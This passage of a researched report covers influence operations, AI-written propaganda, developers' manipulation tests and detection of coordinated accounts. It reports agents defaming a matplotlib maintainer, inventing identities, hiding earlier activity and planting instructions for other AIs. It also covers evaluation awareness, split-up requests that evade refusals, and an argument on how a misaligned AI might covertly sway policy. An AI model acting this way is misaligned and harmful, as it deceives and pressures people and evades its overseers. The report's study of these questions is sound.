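14,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 28,000 voters

Just 1% of users received 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts. Most of them were probably strong Republicans who would have voted for Trump anyway. Even if the agency had won every one of them over from Clinton, that would not have been enough to decide the election. The other 99% shared the remaining 30%, so most of them saw very little.

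This reasoning applies only to direct exposure on Twitter. The agency also ran popular pages on Facebook and Instagram, and the GRU stole and leaked emails from Clinton's party, which the American press covered for weeks. Some of the agency's tweets also reached people through the news. *Most Major Outlets Have Used Russian Tweets as Sources for Partisan Opinion* (Lukito and Wells, 2018) found that American news organisations had quoted the agency's fake personas as if they were ordinary citizens. A study based on Twitter feeds would count people who saw the tweets only in those articles as unexposed.

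Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) studied a later period in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017*. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October 2017 and again a month later, and used Twitter data to identify who had interacted with the agency's accounts. They found no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted with the accounts most were frequent users with a strong interest in politics, and their networks consisted mostly of people who agreed with them, so there was little room to polarise them further.

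Few participants interacted with the agency between the two surveys, so this study could also have missed a modest effect. It couldn't detect changes from before October 2017, including any during the election, and it left out independents, who might have been easier to persuade.

### Whether other campaigns spread further

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated accounts contributed little to the spread of the 49,331 tweets in its sample from the 2019 British election. Some of these accounts may have belonged to genuine activists, because the researchers could tell that accounts were coordinated but not whether they were fake.

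Di Marco and colleagues studied state-backed campaigns using data Twitter released after removing their accounts. They mapped who re-shared whom in each campaign, then simulated a post spreading from the operation's accounts, with an equal chance of passing along each link. They compared this with posts starting from the same number of accounts, chosen either at random or from the centre of the network. The results varied a lot between campaigns, but in several, simulated posts from the operation's accounts spread at least as far as those from central accounts.

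These operators had placed their accounts well, but the simulation can't show whether real users wanted to share the accounts' posts. The networks were also built around the campaigns. In the Spanish one, 140 of the 275 accounts belonged to the operation, and an account can be central to such a small group without anyone else on Twitter noticing it.

### A campaign to change the subject

Some influence operations try to distract people rather than argue with them. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examines one such campaign. Many people had believed that the Chinese government paid members of the public to argue with its critics online. The study used a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China, which contained reports on nearly 44,000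 posts from 2013 and 2014.

Almost all the posts came from government employees, and they rarely argued with anyone. Most praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the state. They came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear protests, as after deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013. King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year nationwide, and concluded that the posts were meant to distract people from subjects that might lead them to protest.

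A survey of opinions couldn't show whether this campaign worked, because a distraction can succeed without changing anyone's mind. Someone who reads a cheerful post about revolutionary martyrs instead of one about a riot may keep the same opinions. The study establishes what officials posted and when, but not whether the posts distracted people. To measure that, researchers would need to know how much people would have discussed the riots without the posts.

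Language models are well suited to filling discussions with praise for a country, because the praise doesn't need to be original or accurate and the operator can ignore replies.

### What AI has changed

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after it started using AI. The site produced more disinformation afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

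This case is more realistic than an experiment in which researchers write the prompts, because the operators chose the subjects, model and drafts themselves. The persuasion result is important because an operator who publishes more usually has to accept worse articles, and this one apparently didn't. However, the site may have gained money or staff around the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase in output.

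If a site publishes twice as many articles, each as persuasive as before, its total effect doubles only if its readership also doubles. If the same readers are spread over twice as many articles, the effect stays about the same. Covering more subjects might attract some new readers, and it also gives search engines and chatbots more pages to find.

In the Graphika report, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined nine operations that used AI, including Doppelgänger, and found that they had become faster and larger but that their content was still poor and their real audiences were small. CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the AI in the published articles. Falsos Amigos, a network that was probably based in China, disguised articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as its own, but some of its pictures still had CGTN's logo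 on them.

These findings are compatible with those of Wack and colleagues, because a text can persuade people in a survey and still find no readers outside it. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no real engagement, which suggests the same problem. Goldstein and colleagues' 2023 predictions were right about cost and volume, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy consider the wider expectation of convincing, sophisticated campaigns "largely overstated".

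Their sample is biased, though, because researchers can only study the operations that somebody has caught, and an operation that leaves prompts in its articles is easier to catch. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* describes a different trend on X, where Russian and Chinese accounts came to behave more like humans between 2024 and 2026 instead of flooding the platform with generated text. The company sells analysis of such threats and so has a commercial reason to find them sophisticated, but Graphika sells similar services and reached a less alarming conclusion.

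A site's own engagement can be a poor measure of an operation's reach. CopyCop's posts received very little engagement, yet the French agency Viginum found that the operation had achieved very high visibility. This can happen when few people visit the sites but others repeat the stories.

### How Storm-1516 gets people talking

Of the Russian operations, Storm-1516 has been the best at getting others to repeat its stories. Researchers at Clemson University first identified it in December 2023, and Microsoft later named it, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516*. Some former employees of the Internet Research Agency are thought to be members, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports links to the GRU.

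Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, call its method narrative laundering. The operators invent a story and place it online, often on a site that looks like a news outlet. Influencers whose followers are likely to believe it then pass it on, sometimes for money. If the story catches on, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill and Warren discussed a newer study that followed 11 of these stories over a year and a half. Each story accused Zelenskyy or his family of buying luxuries, such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti or a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The researchers measured what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained a word specific to the story, such as "Cartier". Almost nobody used the two words together before the story appeared, so nearly all later posts containing both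 must have been about the story. In the week after a story came out, such posts made up an average of 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

That is a large share for a false story about a shopping trip. For comparison, in an experiment by King, Schneer and White, American news outlets that published together on the same subject raised a week's discussion of a policy area by roughly 9%.

The 8% includes posts by the operation's own accounts and posts that debunked a story or joked about it, since these also contained the word "Cartier". Linvill described the 11 stories as very well documented, and researchers are more likely to document a story that spreads, so the average for everything Storm-1516 has published is probably lower.

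We also can't tell from the share alone whether a story crowded out other subjects. Suppose there are normally 100,000 posts a week about Zelenskyy. If 8,000 of them are now about jewellery instead of the war, the story has displaced other discussion. But if people post about the jewellery in addition to everything else, 8,700 extra posts would produce the same share:

8,700 / 108,700 ≈ 8%

In that case, people would have discussed the war as much as before. The story may still have damaged Zelenskyy's reputation, but it would not have distracted anyone from the war.

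Linvill suggests that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing what they believe, because policymakers may mistake one for the other. An American legislator who keeps seeing posts about Ukrainian corruption might conclude that voters have turned against aid to Ukraine. This is plausible, since officials rely on letters and comments to judge public opinion, but the study didn't measure whether any policymaker reacted.

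The stories that spread furthest usually have help from someone prominent. EDMO reports that Western politicians, especially on the far right, have repeated some of them, in some cases unwittingly, and that several stories reached millions of views. Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one. A politician's audience already trusts them, and news outlets may cover a story because a politician mentioned it. The operator needs only one such success and loses very little if dozens of other stories fail.

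### The 2026 midterms

In October 2026, Storm-1516 used the same method against a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. A month-old X account with few followers posted two videos containing a baseless accusation, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The videos were probably made with the help of AI. The operation often films real actors and uses AI to replace their faces.

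Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, and smaller accounts then posted it in replies to politicians and journalists. One of the two videos received about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea. By late the following day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had taken their posts down.

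This went much better for the operators than Doppelgänger's campaign earlier that month, mainly because the three large accounts already had followers. The 857,000 views overstate the number of eligible voters reached, because X can count the same person more than once, some views may have come from bots, and most real viewers could not vote in that race. If the candidate's state had 3% of the country's population and views were spread evenly nationwide, about 26,000 views would have come from that state.

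Persuading people to switch parties may not have been the aim. Linvill told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, thinks operators use the last weeks before an election to provoke anger or fear, which could affect who votes. Nobody seems to have measured whether the videos affected turnout.

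Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*, published three weeks after the election. The Russian attacks on Democratic candidates didn't prevent that victory. They could still have reduced the vote for individual candidates, but that can't be determined from the national result.

Open Measures, a company that monitors social media, mostly tracked domestic rumours. On election day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty voting machines and suggested that these were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans from voting. The rumours weakened considerably after President Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. When he later shared posts that questioned the voting machines, the claims excited some activists but did not spread widely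 again.

It's hard to separate the effect of Trump's statement from that of everything else that happened that week, including the results. But the episode suggests that a prominent person can affect a rumour more than thousands of ordinary accounts can, and that even a president can't always revive one. An operator who gets a politician to repeat a story makes it more likely to spread, but can't be sure that it will.

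Public assessments by governments have added little so far. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reports on a classified study of the 2024 presidential election. The study found that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns, but it found no evidence of successful interference. American intelligence agencies often use "interference" to mean tampering with votes or voting systems, rather than influencing voters. If the study used the word that way, its conclusion doesn't show whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

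### Whether the threat is overstated

There are reasons besides the two Twitter studies to think people overstate the threat. Operators compete for attention with news organisations, politicians and people's friends, and most get little of it. The people they do reach tend to agree with them already. Before the many elections of 2024, AI companies and researchers warned about AI-generated disinformation, but at the end of the year Meta concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way".

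People also sometimes overestimate the power of influence operations. In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, Graphika examined viral claims that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots supporting Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK. It found no notable decline in activity. Anyone who assumed that these movements' online support came largely from Russia had underestimated how much of it came from their fellow citizens.

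The most common of the three main replies is that past operations were crude and future ones won't be. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that uses AI to profile users and write messages for each of them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign run this way by late 2025. Better writing alone also wouldn't bring operators the readers they lack.

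Researchers' limited access to data is a good reason to be less certain that effects are small. X has made its data more expensive and harder to use, which is partly why Linvill and Warren counted keywords instead of collecting every post. The US government has also scaled back its work against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, and Matishak reports that officials planned no public warnings before the midterms, unlike in 2024. But the missing data could just as easily contain more failures, and researchers have more reason to publish when they find a successful operation.

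The most convincing reply is that influence operations can do harm without changing votes. Anthropic found that one actor had used Claude to write testimony that someone then delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. Others prepared dossiers against the UN's independent human rights investigators. This material was meant for a small number of diplomats and officials, so any effect it had would not appear in engagement figures or opinion polls.

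Influence operations may also make people distrust elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If so, exaggerated warnings about influence operations help the operators. But Americans also have many domestic reasons to distrust their elections. Matishak notes one of them, Trump's repeated claims that the system is broken. No study has separated the effect of foreign operations from these domestic causes.

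Sceptics who doubt that influence operations change votes in national elections have the better evidence. Covert posts by fake accounts have repeatedly failed to find an audience, and so far AI has mostly increased the number of such posts. The sceptics' evidence is much weaker for stories that a politician or an established outlet repeats, because the studies of 2016 measured exposure in people's own feeds and would have missed most of the audience for those stories.

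A platform could answer more of this question than outside researchers can. When X removed the October videos, some users had already seen them, while others who followed the same accounts had not yet opened the app that day. X could survey both groups about the candidate and compare their answers. Users who check the app more often may differ in other ways, so X would need to adjust for that, but the comparison would measure any change in opinion among the people the operation reached.

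## What AI systems can do alone and have done unasked

People directed all the influence operations in the previous section, even where AI wrote most of the text. People were also behind the misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the influence operations it found used the company's most capable models. These cases therefore can't show what a current AI agent could do if left to run a whole campaign alone, or whether an agent would start manipulating people unasked.

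### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a test of whether its models can run an influence operation from start to finish. The company connects a model to simulated social media platforms and tells it to run a covert campaign. In one scenario, the model must use astroturfing to reduce enthusiasm for a candidate and keep that candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it must find existing divisions between groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture. The software also simulates moderators and other users who push back against the campaign.

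Anthropic runs the test on helpful-only models, which have had little or no safety training. A normally trained model would refuse the task, so the test would measure its willingness rather than its ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model) includes results from a voter suppression scenario and a polarisation scenario, each with 70 success criteria. On average, the model met 59.5% of the criteria in the voter suppression scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario. Anthropic concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most steps, and outside evaluators reached a similar conclusion.

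By July, Anthropic had made the test harder. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that a model now has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. The model can read the replies to its posts, and it may be given a new objective halfway through the campaign. The hardest level involves more personas, more platforms and a longer campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times, up from three, at each level and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

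| Helpful-only model | Version of the test | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April, share of 70 criteria | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April, share of 70 criteria | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, share of 70 criteria | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July, points out of 32 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July, points out of 32 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
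| Claude Mythos 5 | July, points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July, points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | July, points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The April and July scores aren't comparable, because the tasks and the scoring both changed and no model in the table was tested on both versions. On the July version, Mythos 5.1 scored about five points more than Mythos 5 in each scenario and got roughly 90% of the available points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, places it above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

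### Why Anthropic calls the result inconclusive

Anthropic uses the test to judge whether a model has reached one of two tiers of manipulation risk. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

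The 10% figure is hard to interpret. If a person handles 15 of a campaign's 200 steps, human involvement is only 7.5%, but those 15 steps could include choosing the targets and deciding what to tell them.

Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. One reason is that the model scored close to the maximum, so the test can no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. The other is that Claude played the users the campaign was trying to influence. Tier 2 depends partly on whether people come to trust the AI and whether their beliefs stay changed, and simulated users can't establish either.

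The second reason is strong because the test awards points for carrying out a campaign, and real operators have carried out large campaigns that hardly anyone read. A high score suggests that a helpful-only model could replace much of an operator's staff, but it doesn't show that the campaign would reach an audience. Academic simulations of influence operations have the same weakness.

But if simulated users can never show that a model has reached Tier 2, no score on this test can. Anthropic handles similar doubt about weapons differently. In its Opus 5 system card, it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumes its recent models can and protects them accordingly. Anthropic could likewise treat Mythos 5.1 as Tier 2 until a better test showed otherwise. Instead, it says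 it is improving its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test.

In July, Anthropic considered Opus 5 well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. Less than two months later, Mythos 5.1 was in the Tier 2 range, though it scored only 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 in the polarisation scenario and six points higher in the voter suppression scenario. Either the models improved a great deal in that time, or small differences near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to.

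### What the fully trained models refuse

The fully trained versions of these models refused both scenarios. Mythos Preview, for example, met almost none of the criteria because it generally declined from the start. These refusals are reassuring for requests that openly describe a plan to suppress votes, but an operator can divide the work into pieces that look like ordinary office tasks.

Anthropic tests for this with a separate set of 160 conversations based on 16 scenarios. A simulated user asks for help with tasks such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing text, and only gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Even partial help counts as a failure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but refused to write the posting schedule and the account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Reviewers across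 several subjects found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what a user wanted, and sometimes agreed to something it had already refused. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in conversations about influence operations.

These weaknesses resemble what happened with the Malaysian platform, where Claude refused some requests and the operators then negotiated milder wording.

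A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic looks for internal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test and that this affects what it does. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found these signs in 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit is separate from the campaign test, but a simulated social network is probably also easy to recognise as a test. A model might refuse there because it suspects that someone is checking, or a helpful-only model might try harder because nobody can get hurt. The finding extends beyond the restricted Mythos 5.2, because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same model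 with stricter safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### How three companies set their thresholds

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most serious risks. Anthropic includes its tiers in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

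Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI included persuasion among the risks it tracked in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but dropped it from the April 2025 version. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

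Anthropic's threshold depends largely on how much of a campaign the AI can carry out, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much people change. A model that ran 70 fake news sites without help would go a long way towards Anthropic's Tier 2 even if nobody read them, but without readers it would not reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Google DeepMind's definition also refers to changes that happen while people interact with the model, so it may miss indirect persuasion. Someone who reads a newspaper article never interacts with the model that wrote it.

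OpenAI's investigators look for malicious customers. This approach suits operations that a customer sets up, and the investigators have exposed many of them. It is less suited to an agent that starts manipulating people during a legitimate task, because there is no malicious customer to find.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent was responding to a request for a minor speed improvement, which the project had labelled as a good first task for new contributors. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the submission, which was clearly AI-generated. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated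 Article* reproduces the post's opening lines, in which the agent insisted that nothing was wrong with its code.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh, the maintainer, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He considers it the first case of its kind outside a laboratory and worries that agents already in use could carry out blackmail threats.

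The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. It was meant to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts, and the operator switched it between several models. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication.

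We have only an anonymous person's word for this, and someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. 404 Media warns that people were overhyping such agents at the time, and that humans were clearly behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents.

Even if the operator is telling the truth, their choices contributed to the agent's behaviour. OpenClaw users describe their agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, and this agent's file included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. An employer who gave a press officer those instructions and then read nothing the officer published would bear some responsibility for the result. The operator also gave the agent a blog. Without it, the agent's complaint would probably have stayed in the discussion beneath the code, where the maintainers could have hidden it.

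The post didn't get the code accepted, but it won over some readers. Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, mostly where people had seen its post first. His count was informal and covered only people who chose to comment, so it is weak evidence of what readers in general thought. The technology site Ars Technica later withdrew an article about the dispute because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

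### Invented people in a cybersecurity test

MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh from an account that was recognisably an AI agent's. In July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, another agent went further by inventing people to support it when it pressed a maintainer to approve malicious code.

AISI compared seven models on two simulated computer networks, where the agents had to solve a challenge such as finding a piece of protected data. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures imply that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%).

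The 21% probably overstates how often the behaviour would arise independently, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosted the project's code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, the agent researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities to lobby one of them. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. It planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. None of this worked. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected it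 was malicious opened it in a secure environment.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. That may have pushed the agent towards more extreme methods, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had all the information they needed. Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), responded by calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely.

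The agent might have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, left open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI was still analysing this when it published its report, and the results so far were mixed. The agent's attempt to make its earlier activity look harmless doesn't show that it knew the people were real, because it might have done the same in an exercise it believed to be fictional. AISI also could not yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside tests.

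Each agent was trying to influence one person who was keeping it from finishing a task, not public opinion on a political question. They used two techniques familiar from influence operations, a public attack and a set of fake supporters, and we don't know of anyone who suggested either technique to them.

### Training a model to win an audience

An AI can also become more deceptive because of what its developer rewards. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, tests what happens when models compete for an audience's approval. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models acted as the audience and chose between competing texts. The researchers then trained the two models on the winning texts.

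The training made the texts more effective but less honest, even though the researchers had told the models to remain truthful. In the results that El and Zou highlight, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

The 188.6% increase is relative, so its importance depends on the starting rate. If two in every hundred posts contained disinformation before training, about six would afterward.

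This probably happened because some winning texts exaggerated or made things up, and the models learned to imitate whatever the winners had in common. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive, but the false claims did not seem to make them more persuasive. Training could therefore increase deception even if deception isn't why texts win.

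A simulated audience may also be easier to fool than a real one, because it can't check a claim or remember that a company misled it last year. And the models were much smaller than current commercial ones, whose developers also train them to be honest. But a marketing firm that trained an open model on whichever posts got the most clicks would be closely repeating this experiment, and if it never measured how honest the posts were, which it might not, it could run a disinformation campaign without planning to.

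### Whether an AI with its own aims would choose slow persuasion

In all these cases, the behaviour served a task or a reward that people had chosen. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI with lasting aims that people would oppose. He argued that it would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both are useful for almost any goal. If it expected resistance, he thought, it would cooperate until it was strong enough not to need to. He listed social manipulation among the abilities that would help it most, since the AI could use it to recruit human supporters and persuade governments to adopt its preferred policies.

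Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) and Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) describe how a society's judgement could deteriorate as people use ever better AI tools to persuade each other, until the society can no longer deal sensibly with more advanced AI. This could happen even if the AI had no aims of its own. Barnes was unsure whether to treat this as a separate threat or as part of the wider problem of controlling AI.

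An AI with its own aims might prefer to influence public opinion slowly because it would lose little if the attempt had no effect. People would probably shut it down if it tried to copy itself to another server and failed. But if it published a thousand articles against AI regulation, each would look like something a person might have written, and most would be legal. If the articles worked, voters and politicians would remove restrictions on AI themselves, so the AI would not need to overpower anyone.

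Patience is less useful than this argument assumes, because persuasion fades. On the assumptions used earlier for a monthly campaign (three percentage points per article, with 40% of any effect surviving each month), the total effect on readers never exceeds five points. If the articles reach 1% of a population, the average shift is at most 0.05 points, whether the AI continues for one year or twenty. The AI gains from waiting only if part of each effect is permanent. About 15% of the effect of AI conversations remained after five to ten months. If 15% of an article's effect never faded, ten years of monthly articles would add

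120 × 0.01 × 3 × 0.15 = 0.54 points

That could decide a very close referendum, but only if nobody argued the other side for ten years. Reaching ten times as many people would multiply both results by ten, so reaching more people helps much more than continuing for longer. An AI can write ten times as many articles at little cost, but human operators have mostly failed to get ten times as many people to read theirs.

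A long campaign would also have to continue after the model running it is replaced, and the new model would have to share the aim. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and its successor two months later. The AISI agents passed accounts and instructions to later agents through public messages, so this kind of continuity is possible. But those agents were all working on the same assigned challenge, which is much easier to arrange than an aim that persists through retraining.

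Published text also leaves evidence. An investigator can compare articles years later, as happened with the French agency's sites, and a provider may have records of what its model wrote. An AI would find it easier to hide its aim than the campaign itself, because an article against AI regulation looks the same whether an AI wrote it for its own reasons or a lobbying firm ordered it.

An AI trying to change policy would probably do better to focus on a few decision-makers. Two votes would have reversed the decision on Southern California's heating rules, and the agents in the matplotlib and AISI cases each focused on a maintainer. An AI could also slant the help it gives its own users, as writing assistants did in experiments. A popular model would already have millions of users, so it would not need to find an audience. However, its developer could look for the slant by asking the same questions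 in many ways.

There is no known case of an AI trying to shift public opinion for a purpose of its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken both arguments.

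Monitoring real use avoids some of that problem. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, which it concluded served the user's task rather than an independent goal. That evidence is most relevant to agents whose work the company can see. It doesn't cover an agent like MJ Rathbun, which ran on a private operator's machine and published a post that the operator says nobody had read beforehand.

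## How platforms and AI companies find and remove operations

An AI company can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's machine, but if the model posts on social media, the platform can see the accounts it uses, whichever company made the model. Platforms and researchers look mainly for accounts that act together, because a single fake account can be very hard to tell from a real person's, while many accounts run by the same operator tend to have something in common.

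### Finding accounts that act together

Most methods follow the steps that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020). An investigator starts with a suspicion, for example that some accounts are pushing the same websites, and lists the links each account shared and when it shared them. A program measures how similar each pair of accounts is, drops the weak similarities and groups the accounts that are still connected. Then a person examines the groups.

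Two accounts that share a link everyone is sharing may have nothing to do with each other, so rare links should count for more. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, weight each link by how unusual it is. A common formula is

weight = times the account shared the link × ln(all accounts / accounts that shared the link)

If account A's weights for the various links are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and account B's are *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, then

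similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / [√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …)]

The result is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if they shared the same links in the same proportions.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing a bypass. Half of them share the local paper's article, which gets a weight of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Only five accounts share each of several obscure blog posts, which get a weight of ln 200 ≈ 5.30. Account A shares the article and two of the blog posts. Account B shares the same three links and one more blog post. Account C shares the article and a blog post that neither A nor B shared. The similarity between A and B is

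(0.69² + 5.30² + 5.30²) / (7.52 × 9.20) ≈ 0.82

A and C have only the article in common, so their similarity is

0.69² / (7.52 × 5.34) ≈ 0.01

B and C also score 0.01. Without the weights, A and C would have scored 0.41 just because both had read the local paper.

The next step is to decide which similarities are too strong to be chance. Before the 2024 US election, *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) kept only pairs of accounts whose posts had a similarity of at least 0.95, then flagged the most central 0.5% of accounts in the resulting network. This kind of rule is simple, but it can flag people even when nobody is coordinating.

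*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares the timing of accounts' posts with what chance would produce. Two accounts that post about the bypass within minutes of each other every morning could have the same operator or belong to two commuters who check their phones at the same time. The researchers measured the gaps between two accounts' posts, then randomly shuffled the times 100 times to see how often chance produced gaps as short. If the shuffling keeps each account's usual posting hours, the commuters no longer look suspicious.

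The results depended heavily on how the researchers shuffled the times. They studied 26 known operations and up to seven kinds of activity in each, such as reposting or using hashtags. With the loosest definition of chance, coordination should have been easy to detect in 84% of these cases. The figure was 36% with a definition that allowed for everybody reacting to a viral post at once. The researchers also found unusually tight clusters in nearly every case, including many where the clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts. A tight cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that there is an operation.

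This is why a person has to examine the clusters. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) examined what a cluster of accounts on X was promoting and found a YouTube channel and six mock news outlets, four of which published identical content. Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that kept swapping seven usernames, including ProTrumpMvmt and AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts pretended to raise money for both sides.

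### How accurate these methods are

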